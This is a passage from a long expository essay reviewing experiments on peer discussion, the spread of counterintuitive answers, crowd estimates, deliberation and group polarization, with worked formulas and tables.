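Most questions that students discuss in class have a right answer and reasons to support it, but no short proof. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, used 86 such questions with 208 students in six of their own psychology courses. Each student chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, discussed the question with a neighbor and answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 65% to 72%.

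When partners disagreed, 42% of the wrong answers became right and 21% of the right ones became wrong. Final answers matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time. If students had always followed that partner, 69% of answers would have been right. If they had always adopted a right answer when either partner had it, 80% would have been right. The actual figure was 72%, which is closer to 69%. Students did better than confidence alone would predict, but they often ended with a wrong answer even when one partner had the right one.

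With both partners' confidence held constant, being right multiplied the odds of keeping an answer by 4.5, about the same effect as being seven points more confident on the ten-point scale. The analysis probably overstates the role of arguments somewhat, because a single number measures confidence only crudely, and some of the apparent effect of being right may come from confidence that the rating missed.

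Arguments therefore best explain group success on intellective tasks where a member can both prove the right answer and show why the tempting one is wrong, as on the Linda problem. Confidence matters more when the member who is right can't do both, as on the stamp puzzle, or is too unsure to speak. On judgmental tasks, such as recognizing a face or judging a stream of discs, confidence may be the best guide a group has, if it reflects what members know. If most members share a misleading impression, neither confidence nor discussion is likely to correct it.

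## Can a correct but counterintuitive answer spread from person to person?

In a group of four or five, a member who has a proof can explain it to everyone. In a larger population, most people would hear it second-hand or third-hand, so it can spread only if the people it convinces can convince others. This might fail, because when people in experiments pass on a story or an idea, it tends to lose content and drift towards whatever is easier to believe. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether arguments can prevent this, using the bat and ball problem and the Paul and Linda problem.

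### Twelve classes in Lyon

The first experiment involved 226 psychology students in 12 classes of 11 to 25. Students first worked alone, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and then once a minute for four minutes. In six classes, each student then talked with up to eight people sitting nearby to try to get the whole class to agree. In the other six, students could look at their neighbors' answers but not speak. The students kept recording their answers until nobody changed them.

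In the classes that talked, the odds of a correct answer rose about two and a half times each minute for the first five minutes, on both problems. In the silent classes, the odds did not rise on the Linda problem and rose by about 16% a minute on the bat and ball problem, more slowly than when the same students worked alone.

The right answer spread from only two students out of 14 in one class and three out of 24 in another, even though students with wrong answers were very sure of them (on average 8.0 out of 10 for the bat and ball, 8.8 for Linda). But in one of the classes that discussed the problem, nobody had the right answer at the start or the end of the discussion. In earlier experiments, some small groups worked out the right answer even though none of their members had started with it.

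People sometimes learn from answers given without reasons, despite the result in the silent classes. Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, gave the bat and ball problem and two other misleading puzzles to groups of 20 people at linked computers, and paid them for every correct answer. Participants answered each puzzle five times, and after the first time they could see the previous answers of the people linked to them. Right answers spread in three of the four network layouts. The payment may explain the difference from the silent classes, because it gave people a reason to check a surprising answer, and "five cents" is easy to check once someone has suggested it.

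These participants did no better on their first attempt at the next puzzle, and Rahwan and colleagues conclude that they had copied the answers without adopting the reasoning. That conclusion may be too strong, because each of the three puzzles has a tempting wrong answer but requires a different method. A person could fully understand one solution and still get the next puzzle wrong. The Swiss students who discussed the Linda problem had an easier test, since their new problem had the same structure as the old one.

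### Retelling a proof for eight generations

Newspapers and television reach more people than conversation does, but their audiences can't ask questions. To find out whether a written argument survives repeated retelling, Claidière and colleagues recruited 423 people online. The first 30 answered the Linda problem and explained their answers, and the researchers picked four complete, correct explanations at random. Each person in the next generation answered the problem, read one of the four explanations, and could then change their answer before writing their own argument. From each of the four chains, the researchers drew one complete argument by someone who had first answered "cannot be determined" and gave it to the following generation, repeating this process until the eighth generation.

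The main measure was the transmission rate, the share of people starting with the usual wrong answer who both switched to the correct one and wrote out a complete proof. It was roughly 40% and showed no clear trend over the generations. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are also compatible with a decline from 40% to 25% over the length of the chains.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had tried something similar in 1932, and the arguments he used lost nearly all their content after a few retellings. But those arguments were long and weren't particularly relevant to the participants, who were told to memorize them. The people in the new chains had to persuade someone, and they mostly didn't repeat what they had read. One participant received a proof in brief notes, with one line for each case, and wrote a full paragraph explaining why there were only two cases and who was looking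 at whom in each. The participant had evidently understood the proof and written a new one.

A further experiment with 295 people tested this idea by giving half of them only a fragment of an argument, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". Fragments convinced 22% of those who had been wrong, while complete arguments convinced 50%. Of the 26 people convinced by a fragment, 18 (69%) then wrote out the whole proof, about the same share as among those who had read a complete one (66%). So people can fill in what a careless speaker leaves out. However, the few convinced by a fragment were probably better reasoners than the rest, and some may have solved the puzzle just by looking at it again.

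The researchers also gave the chains help that real ones lack, by throwing out the failures at every step and passing on only complete proofs. Without that help, if each listener started out wrong and had a 40% chance of becoming able to pass on the proof, it would survive seven steps less than once in 500 attempts. The experiment shows that the argument stays convincing as it passes between people who understand it, but many people at each step did not understand it.

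### Majorities and authorities

Some theorists of cultural evolution explain the spread of strange beliefs by a tendency to copy the majority or prestigious individuals. Claidière and colleagues tested both tendencies on the Linda problem. They told 156 people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the same answer, either the right one or the usual wrong one. Some also read an argument for each answer. Another 160 people learned the correct answer from the experimenters themselves, with or without a proof.

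| What people with the usual wrong answer received | Share who switched to the right one |
| --- | --- |
| A fragment of the proof | 22% |
| A complete proof | 50% |
| The news that 45 of 50 people chose the right answer | 0% |
| The same news, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| The news that 45 of 50 chose the wrong answer, with an argument for each | 47% |
| The experimenters' word | 39% |
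| The experimenters' word and a proof | 78% |

Nobody with the wrong answer switched just from hearing that most others had chosen the right one. Only about 30 such people heard this, so the true rate of switching could be as high as 10%, but it is clearly far below the rate with an argument. When people had arguments, a majority for the right answer seemed to help a little. That difference could be chance, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

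On this puzzle, authority worked better, at least on the people who heard it directly, but it could hardly spread the answer beyond them. Only 7 of the 22 who accepted the experimenters' word could give a complete reason for the answer, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read the proof. The others mostly made up bad arguments, and none of them wrote that the experimenters had told them the answer. In a follow-up, three of these bad arguments led only one of 35 people to the right answer with a correct reason. In another, 28 people read that "the experimenters told us that was the right answer". Four switched to that answer, and one of the 28 repeated the argument.

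### How far would it spread?

To see what these rates would mean for a population, Claidière and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who try the puzzle alone and then read arguments from randomly chosen members of the previous generation. A new 1,000 take their place each time. If *p* is the share of one generation with a correct argument, the share in the next is

*p*′ = *b* + (1 − *b*) *e* (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ).

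- *b* is the share who find the proof alone, which the researchers set at 10%.
- *N* is the number of arguments each person reads.
- *e* is the transmission rate, the chance that someone who is wrong and reads at least one correct argument will accept it and be able to state it.
- 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the chance that at least one of the *N* arguments is correct.

Suppose everyone starts with the proof, each person reads one argument, and *e* is 90%. In the next generation, 10% find the proof alone and 90% of the rest learn it, which makes 91%. The generation after that has only a 91% chance of reading a correct argument, and its share falls to 84%. The decline stops when *p*′ equals *p*. For *N* = 1, that happens at

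*p* = *b* / (1 − (1 − *b*)*e*) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 53%.

So even a proof that convinces nine in ten listeners would end up accepted by about half the population. In the experiment with fragments, complete arguments convinced only 33% of listeners.

| Transmission rate (*e*) | 1 argument | 2 arguments | 3 arguments | 4 arguments | Very many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 14% | 21% | 29% | 34% | 40% |
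| 50% | 18% | 37% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| 90% | 53% | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

(Claidière and colleagues report that three arguments are enough for a majority when *e* is 50%. The formula puts three just short of one.)

These figures suggest that one-off messages do little to spread the answer. At a rate of 33%, a broadcast that gives everyone the proof once would leave 40% of its audience able to explain the answer, including the 10% who would have found it anyway. If each person in the next generation hears one argument from someone in that audience, the share drops to 22%, then to 16% in the following generation, and eventually levels off at 14%. Hearing the question argued several times makes a much larger difference. Hearing it from different people may also help. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution,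 cites an experiment in which people passed on more after learning once from each of two people than after learning twice from the same person.

The model probably understates the effect of discussion, because it gives each person a single chance of being convinced, however many correct arguments they read. This is why the first row can't rise above 40%. In the Lyon classes, students who didn't accept the first explanation could object and hear another, and whole classes came to agree. If every correct argument had its own one-in-three chance of convincing someone, ten arguments per person would bring the share to 98%. That is surely too optimistic, because someone who has rejected a proof once is likely to reject a similar one, so the true share should lie between 40% and 98%.

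### When wrong arguments persuade too

The simulation also assumes that nobody with the right answer gives it up. That was true of the small number of people tested on the Linda problem, but it fails on questions where there are plausible arguments for a wrong answer. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, asked people 15 questions about personal finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn more than passive ones after fees, and paid them to record the reasons for their answers. Other participants answered the same questions, learned what one of these speakers had chosen, and sometimes also heard the recording.

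When the speaker was right and the listener was wrong, the listener switched 43% of the time after learning only the speaker's answer and 56% of the time after also hearing the explanation. Explanations therefore helped correct answers spread, but they did not protect people who were already right. About 23% of these people gave up their answer after encountering a wrong one, with or without an explanation. On the question about funds, more than half of the explanations for the wrong answer claimed that active managers can react quickly to the market, which is a relevant consideration and was among the most persuasive arguments offered.

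If 23% of the people who find a proof alone abandoned it whenever they read a wrong argument, the equilibrium for *N* = 1 and *e* = 90% would fall from 53% to 46%. The loss is modest because so few people find the proof alone. It would be larger on questions like the finance ones, where more than half of people were right to begin with.

### When the listener has to trust someone

A proof about Linda is unusual because every listener already accepts its premises. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019) point out that nearly all practically important beliefs also require some trust, for example that the scientists who tested a vaccine didn't invent their data. They studied whether people can pass on a good reason for trusting someone.

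About 600 American and Japanese participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer, in ten rounds. During the first nine, most of them saw that another participant (invented by the researchers) was always right, or that the majority of a group was. In the tenth, most people first chose the wrong line, then switched to follow this expert or majority. But when the researchers asked them to persuade the next person, most of those who had switched didn't mention why. The Americans who had followed a majority were the only group in which most people (57%) gave that reason. Others described features of the lines that supposedly showed which was longer, although they had first judged the other line to be longer.

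Stating the reason would have helped less than letting people see the evidence for themselves. When other participants read an accurate description of the expert's or majority's record, their odds of following that expert or majority were 65% lower in the United States and 92% lower in Japan than among people who had watched the record build up. The description may have been less persuasive because readers doubted it, even though its writer stood to gain only if they answered correctly. The first experiment also qualifies the result about majorities on the Linda problem, where people ignored 45 strangers whose ability they knew nothing about. In the experiment, people readily followed a majority they had seen answer correctly nine times.

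Information about a claim's reliability also gets lost in ordinary retelling. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), people listened to an economic forecast and passed it on in a voice message. The retelling lost about 34% of the information about what the forecast predicted and 91% of the information about how reliable it was. The speakers remembered the reliability information when asked, and a reminder on the screen eliminated the gap between the two losses. A listener who can check a proof doesn't need this information, because the proof itself contains the grounds for believing the answer.

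Trust can nevertheless preserve an idea that is hard to explain, if each generation can see who succeeds. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 3,450 people in 20 populations had to discover the hidden order of six pictures with as few comparisons as possible. One common method follows a fixed list of 15 comparisons. A better one adapts to the results so far and sometimes needs only five, but is harder to describe and learn. Over 12 generations, the fixed list came to dominate nine of the ten populations in which learners couldn't see how well their teachers had done. In the other ten, where learners could see the scores and choose whom to learn from, the better method dominated eight. Demonstrations helped preserve it more than written descriptions did.

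### From puzzles to the motion of the Earth

Claidière and colleagues want to explain how ideas such as heliocentrism won acceptance, even though everyone can see the Sun move and nobody feels the Earth moving. They note that Galileo, Newton and Einstein owed their prestige to their theories, so prestige can't have made the theories spread in the first place. But a few famous successes don't show how often good arguments for counterintuitive ideas failed, because the failures are much less likely to be remembered.

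Unlike such ideas, the puzzles are ones in which nobody has much at stake. A student may be certain that the ball costs ten cents, but she hasn't taught it for 20 years or built a career on it. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought scientists' commitments could make them deeply reluctant to accept revolutionary theories. Claidière and colleagues reply that mathematicians promptly accepted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, even though it destroyed a project to which leading figures such as David Hilbert had committed themselves. This is good evidence that a proof can overcome commitment, but Gödel's readers could check every step, whereas someone weighing the case for a moving Earth has to take the astronomers' observations on trust.

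Mercier and colleagues accept that most people today believe scientific theories because they trust teachers and scientists. Arguments therefore probably persuade people mainly among specialists who can check each other's claims, while the public mainly decides whom to believe. Mercier and colleagues found that people are least able to pass on their reasons for believing something when those reasons rest on trust in a source. They cite research on an internet forum where parents who favored vaccination mostly defended it with their own experience, although they had presumably vaccinated their children because they trusted medical advice.

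## Does debate in small groups make a crowd's average estimate more accurate?

If someone collects many independent guesses about, for example, the height of the Eiffel Tower, the average is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Francis Galton described this effect, known as the wisdom of crowds, in 1907. Many researchers have expected discussion to make a crowd's average less accurate, because people who argue influence each other and their guesses are no longer independent.

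### Why averaging works

Suppose three people guess that the tower is 200, 300 and 400 meters tall. It is 324 meters tall, so their average of 300 is off by 24, while two of the three are off by much more. Their errors partly cancel because they point in opposite directions. For squared errors, the relationship is exact:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity.

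Diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. In the example, the individuals' squared errors average 7,243 and the diversity is 6,667. The difference, 576, is the crowd's squared error, so the crowd's estimate is off by 24. A crowd can therefore be accurate because its members are accurate or because they disagree.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, showed how easily a crowd's estimates lose their diversity. They seated 144 students in Zurich at separate computers, in sessions of 12, and asked six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, all 12 estimates on another two, and no information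 about others' estimates on the last two.

When the students saw other people's estimates, their own became more similar, but the error of the crowd's average did not fall significantly. The true value had been in the middle of the range of estimates and was now closer to its edge. The students also became more confident.

The formula also implies that if diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the individuals' average error must fall. Seeing the other numbers therefore made the typical student's estimate more accurate, even though it didn't improve the crowd's average. Because the students couldn't give each other reasons, the experiment shows the effect of seeing other people's estimates but not the effect of debate.

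How accurate a crowd seems also depends on the kind of average used. The true number of murders was 198, but the students' first guesses had a mean of 838 because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues instead used the geometric mean, which was 174. It averages the logarithms of the guesses, so a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

### Bias and spread

A second formula shows how accuracy depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose someone draws *m* independent estimates from a large population. The bias is the distance between the population's average estimate and the truth, and the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates. The expected squared error of the average is then

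bias² + spread²/*m*.

A larger crowd reduces the random error in the average estimate, but not the bias that its members share. If people generally underestimate the height of a tower, asking a million more of them won't correct the mistake.

In an invented example, individuals' estimates have a bias of 10 and a spread of 40. After discussing the question, groups of five reach estimates with a bias of 5 and a spread of 15.

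| Number of estimates averaged | Squared error, individuals | Squared error, groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,700 | 250 |
| 4 | 500 | 81 |
| 20 | 180 | 36 |
| 1,400 | 101 | 25 |

The average of four group estimates, which take 20 people to produce, has a smaller error than the average of 1,400 individual estimates. It would be more accurate than the average of a crowd of any size, because averaging more individuals can't bring the error below 100. A single group's estimate would be less accurate than the average of the 1,400, because estimates vary too much from group to group.

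### Five thousand people in an auditorium

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found a similar pattern at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A researcher on stage asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as how many goals were scored at the 2010 World Cup and what a barrel of oil cost in 1970. People had 20 seconds to write down each estimate. They then formed groups of five, with a sixth person to record the result, and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private.

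Many groups had missing data, so the main comparisons use the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. The average of four consensus estimates had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. One consensus estimate was no better than the average of five initial estimates, and the average of two was no better than the average of ten. Consensus estimates had an advantage only when three or more were averaged.

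A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. On the four questions the groups didn't discuss, the crowd's average improved by less than 3% between the first and last answers.

On the questions the groups discussed, the consensus estimates were less biased than the averages of the same people's first guesses. Discussion also brought the estimates within each group closer together, as the numbers on the screen had done in Zurich. But it moved the groups' estimates further apart, which Navajas and colleagues compare to group polarization, the shift of a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned.

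The invented example favors the groups by understating the spread of their estimates. If five of its individuals averaged their guesses without discussion, the spread of those averages would be 40/√5, or about 18. The example assumes that discussion lowers this to 15, but in Buenos Aires discussion made the groups' averages more spread out. With a spread of 20, it would still take only six groups, or 30 people, to produce a more accurate average than any number of individuals could. Averaging cancels the differences between groups but does not remove a shared bias.

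After the discussion, the error in people's private estimates fell by 31% on average. Averaging these revised estimates was more accurate overall than averaging the groups' consensus figures, though this depended on the question.

Averaging estimates from people in different groups also produced 26% less error than averaging the same number of estimates from people in the same groups, because people who have just talked to each other tend to make similar mistakes. If the errors of group members had a correlation of 0.8, for example, averaging five people from one group would remove only 16% of the variance, while averaging five from separate groups would remove 80%. Similar mistakes may also explain why, in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), deliberation slightly improved the forecasts of different AI models that had the same information, but not those of three copies of one model.

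The 49% is specific to this experiment, which compared the groups with the crowd's mean on only four questions. On the oil question, the raw guesses had a mean of 6,445 cents and a median of 150, and the true price was 180. Navajas and colleagues removed the most extreme guesses, but a mean is still sensitive to the high ones that remain. When people guessed how often the word "joy" occurs in a song, the crowd's median was exactly right. The median isn't always better. On the World Cup question, the median was 81, the mean was 108 and the right answer was 145. But on some questions, a different average would have left the groups much less room for improvement.

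### What did the groups do in that minute?

A group can improve on its average without any argument, for instance by ignoring an absurd guess or following the member who seems to know the answer. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven rules for combining each group's initial estimates. Three reduced the influence of extreme guesses, three favored members who were more confident or less willing to change their minds, and one was the plain mean. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than the results of any of the seven rules.

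That makes these particular rules unlikely, but it isn't direct evidence that people argued. In a second experiment, Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 students in 20 groups and asked how each group had reached its answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7, and following the members who sounded most confident averaged 6.3. Averaging the estimates scored between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. But people may like to think they reasoned, and the researchers had no record of what the groups said.

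Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, moved the discussion into online chatrooms so that they could read it. (The preprint later appeared in *Nature Communications*, according to ScienceAlert.) They distinguish two ways a group can reach an estimate. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 meters tall. They could drop the two extremes and average the rest, which gives 350 meters. Or they could set their guesses aside and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-story building with stories 3.5 meters high, which also gives 350. The second method breaks a problem into parts people know something about. The researchers named it Collective Fermi Estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for such rough calculations.

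In their first study, 500 people in groups of four discussed each question for up to five minutes. Ten trained raters then scored how much each conversation relied on either method. Conversations rarely combined the two (the ratings had a correlation of −0.92). Errors tended to be smaller when groups relied more on problem decomposition, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), accounting for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. These groups had not started with better guesses, though they may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were willing to work.

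The second study therefore assigned the method at random. Sixty groups watched a short video with instructions before their discussions. Half were told to divide the problem into smaller estimates, and the other half to share their initial numbers and combine them as they liked. The groups told to divide the problem had a smaller error, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.26, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread within the conditions. If errors followed a bell curve, a group told to divide the problem would have a smaller error than a group told to share numbers about 57% of the time.

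The evidence for even this modest effect is thin. The psychologist Tom Stafford, one of the researchers behind DeliData, approves of the work but notes that 30 groups per condition is "not enough for a well powered study" (Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*). The reported *p*-value of 0.04 is roughly what an effect of this size would produce with 120 independent conversations per condition, so the analysis seems to have treated each group's four conversations as independent, although the same people took part in all four. The study also had no condition without instructions, so the advice to divide the problem may have helped, or the advice to share numbers may have kept people from reasoning as they otherwise would have.

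In the third study, 160 people all learned to divide the problem. Half worked in 20 groups of four, and the rest worked alone, writing their calculations in an empty chatroom. Both improved on the questions they had worked through, but those in groups improved more (*d* = 0.58). Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that the method works best when people apply it together. But a group member could also draw on what three other people knew. As with the card task, a stricter test would compare each group with the same number of people working separately, by averaging the final answers of those who worked alone, four at a time.

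### Why some of the reported effects are enormous

The first chatroom study also reports an effect of *d* = 6.22, more than 20 times the effect of the instructions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues got this figure by repeatedly averaging eight consensus estimates picked at random and comparing the errors with those from averages of 32 initial guesses, so it does not measure how much discussion helped a person or even a group. When they compared each real group's consensus with the average of its own members' guesses, the effect was 0.95 and the error was 39% smaller, a large but much more ordinary improvement.

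The difference arises because *d* divides by the spread, and averages have a smaller spread than the things they average. Suppose people in one town are 2 cm taller on average than people in another, and heights in both towns have a spread of 7 cm. For individuals, *d* is 0.29, a difference most people would hardly notice. But averages of 100 people have a spread of only 0.7 cm, so the same 2 cm difference gives a *d* of 2.9 when such averages are compared.

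Resampling also explains the tiny probabilities in the auditorium study, such as *p* = 10⁻⁹⁶ for the advantage of four group estimates over 20 individual ones. Navajas and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of each size from the same 280 groups. They could have drawn a million and reported an even smaller probability without recruiting anyone else. The samples can't show whether the result would hold for other questions.

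Other studies have applied the approach to different kinds of judgment. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite three as replications, including a forecasting study by Dezecache and colleagues and *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether crowds can check politicians' statements. Both of these share an author with the auditorium study, so neither is fully independent of it.

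### Discussion in larger crowds

In Buenos Aires, people talked only within their own group of five, so one group's mistakes could not spread to the next. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested discussion without this separation. At a science festival in 11 French towns, 1,958 visitors took part in 33 groups. The groups averaged about 59 members, and some had more than 200. As in the Lyon classes, people worked alone in silence for five minutes before talking with their neighbors. Each group worked on a single problem.

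On the two puzzles with provable answers, the results were even clearer than in Lyon. The share of right answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Linda problem and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat and ball problem with a baguette and a candy. A majority vote would have given the right answer in two of the 13 groups before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

Debate did not always make the crowd's average more accurate on the two factual questions, which came from the auditorium study. For the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, which is 73, the average moved closer to the truth in all six groups. For the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, it moved closer in two groups and further away in the other two. Yet individuals improved on both questions, and much more on the second. Their average error fell from 55 to 48 for the elevators and from 96 to 52 for the goals.

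The first formula explains how this can happen. Nearly everyone had guessed too few elevators, and discussion raised the guesses overall, which reduced the shared bias. For the World Cup, discussion mainly moved the extreme guesses closer to the others. The people who had made them became more accurate, but diversity fell along with the individual errors, so the error of the average stayed about the same. The same thing happened in Zurich, although participants there, unlike the French visitors, couldn't talk to each other.

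Mercier and Claidière nevertheless conclude that arguments moved people towards the truth on both questions, because in nine of the ten groups people moved closer to the right answer than to the group's initial average. Someone trying to recall the number of goals in a typical match and the number of matches in a World Cup could well persuade a neighbor to give up a wild guess. But Mercier and Claidière did not record what people said, and none of their groups stayed silent throughout. Their evidence that time alone wouldn't have been enough is that estimates did not improve during the five silent minutes.

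Mercier and Claidière gave each remaining group one of two questions about compensation, such as how much a worker should receive for losing a little finger. Nobody can say whether discussion improved those answers, because there is no correct figure to compare them with.

### When discussion pulls the average the wrong way

Discussion looks much less reliable in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020). The researchers recruited 4,000 people online, divided them into groups of 20 and gave each group one of ten questions. Half the groups chatted for three minutes, while people in the other groups saw only each other's estimates and could revise their own. The average estimate became more accurate in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that saw only estimates, and neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

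Becker and colleagues argue that the effect of discussion depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Suppose four people guess 10, 20, 30 and 140, so their average is 50. If one of them dominates the discussion, it will probably be one of the three below the average, who will pull the average down. That helps if the truth is 35 but hurts if it is 80. Discussion improved the average in 69% of groups when most members' first guesses were on the same side of the average as the truth, but in only 40% when most were on the other side. Groups that saw only numbers showed no such difference.

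The person who sent the most messages seemed to have a special influence. A group was more likely to improve if that person's first guess was on the same side of the average as the true answer. Confidence can be a useful clue to what someone knows, but on these questions talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

This account may explain part of the success in Buenos Aires. Before the researchers removed outliers, the right answer and most people's guesses were both below the crowd's average on three of the four discussed questions. Discussion should have helped on those questions even if people just followed whoever talked most. But on the World Cup question, most people had guessed below the average of 108 and the right answer was above it, so a dominant member would usually have pulled the group the wrong way. The consensus estimates were less biased than the initial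 average on this question too, so at least some of the groups' success must have another cause.

The two studies also differ in ways that favor the auditorium groups, which were smaller, met face to face and had to agree on a figure, whereas Becker's participants each gave their own final answer. Becker and colleagues also counted how many groups improved, not how much they improved. If the groups that improved gained more than the others lost, averaging across groups could still produce a better estimate.

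They advise making sure that everyone contributes equally. Dividing a crowd into small groups limits how many people one talkative person can mislead, and if the talkative people err in different directions, averaging the groups' estimates will cancel much of their influence. Averaging will not help when most people are wrong in the same way, because the most talkative members of most groups will probably share the mistake.

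## Why does discussion among people who agree make them more extreme?

When most members of a group lean the same way on an issue, discussing it usually makes them lean further. This shift is known as group polarization, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) calls it a "striking empirical regularity" in *The Law of Group Polarization*. It surprised the first researchers to notice it. According to *Meta-analysis*, a 2024 article on research methods, they had assumed that small groups would settle on the average of their members' opinions.

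The shift can go in either direction. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that if most members favor risk at the start, the group takes more risk than they would alone, and less if most favor caution. Jurors likewise shift towards harsher or more lenient verdicts, depending on which way they leaned at the start.

In everyday speech, polarization usually means that two camps are moving apart. *Knowledge through social networks* warns that researchers also use the word for a single group becoming more extreme, and that the two meanings often conflict. If five people rate a proposal at 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10 and then all move to 9, their group has polarized in the second sense, although its members now agree more. If an opposing group moves towards 1 in the same way, the two camps also move apart.

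A 2026 experiment on the disposal of soil from Fukushima, *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, measures the first kind of polarization by the change in a group's average opinion. The change counts as positive if the group moved further towards the side it started on, and negative if it moved the other way. On the experiment's scale from 1 (disapprove) to 6 (approve), a group that goes from 4.2 to 4.8 scores +0.6. A group that goes from 2.8 to 3.3 scores −0.5, because it started on the disapproving side and became more moderate.

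### A lopsided pool of arguments

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that people polarize because of the arguments they hear. Group members who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side, and each knows some that the others have not thought of.

Five hypothetical councillors are considering whether to close a street to cars. There are six good arguments for closing it and six against, and each doubles the odds in favor of its conclusion. Each councillor knows three of the arguments for closure, though not all know the same three, and they all know the same one against. If they start from even odds, three doublings for closure and one against should bring each of them to odds of 4 to 1 for closure.

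| | Arguments for closure | Arguments against | Confidence in closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each councillor before the discussion | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| Afterwards, if all had known the same three | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| Afterwards, if together they knew all six | 6 | 1 | 97% |
| Afterwards, if opponents had supplied the other five | 6 | 6 | 50% |

In the third row, nobody has reasoned badly about any argument, and it makes sense to become surer after hearing new reasons. The mistake is to treat the seven arguments as a fair sample of all twelve. Members who know that they all started on the same side should expect to hear mostly arguments for that side and give them less weight.

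A pool of arguments can also be lopsided because one side is easier to argue. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median juror had favored before deliberating. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favors arguments for higher awards.

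### Comparing oneself with the group

The other classic explanation is social comparison, which can make a group more extreme without any new arguments. People like to see themselves as at least as committed as their peers to whatever the group values. When they learn that the others are just as committed, some move further to stay ahead. This should happen only when the group admires one direction more than the other. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* contrasts group polarization with Muzafer Sherif's 1930s experiments, in which people judged the movement of a point of light together and converged on the middle. They did not discuss their judgments, and presumably nobody gained anything by seeing the light move further than others did.

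Both explanations predict polarization when most members agree, so Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, formed groups split into two camps of similar size. They reasoned that social comparison should drive the camps further apart, whereas exchanging arguments should bring them closer, since each side would hear reasons it had not considered. In two experiments with 455 students, the camps moved much closer together. The groups also showed some ordinary polarization, but it was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, which fits the argument explanation if people have already heard most of the arguments about them.

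The test assumes that people compare themselves with their own camp. If they compare themselves with everyone in the room, social comparison could also pull them towards the middle. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, had already concluded that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. They were answering Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who held that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found that both mechanisms contribute, with larger effects for arguments. The 2024 article on research methods still treats the dispute as unresolved.

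Repetition is another cause, and it has little to do with learning anything new. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of a group talked about an issue and how often they heard others do so. People became more extreme when they expressed their own view repeatedly. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them as their own. Hearing a colleague adopt your argument may make it seem better, even though you have learned nothing more about the issue.

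### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested polarization on political issues with 63 Colorado citizens in ten groups of about six. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples only with people from their own city.

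The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of the same group also came to agree more with each other. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so the changes were not just a show of unity.

The experiment had no politically mixed groups, so it can't show how much of the shift depended on the members' agreement. It also doesn't show that arguments caused the shift. If five people start at 9, 9, 9, 8 and 4 and the last two give in to the majority, the average rises from 7.8 to 9 and all disagreement disappears, even if nobody offers a reason.

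### When a group shares a bias

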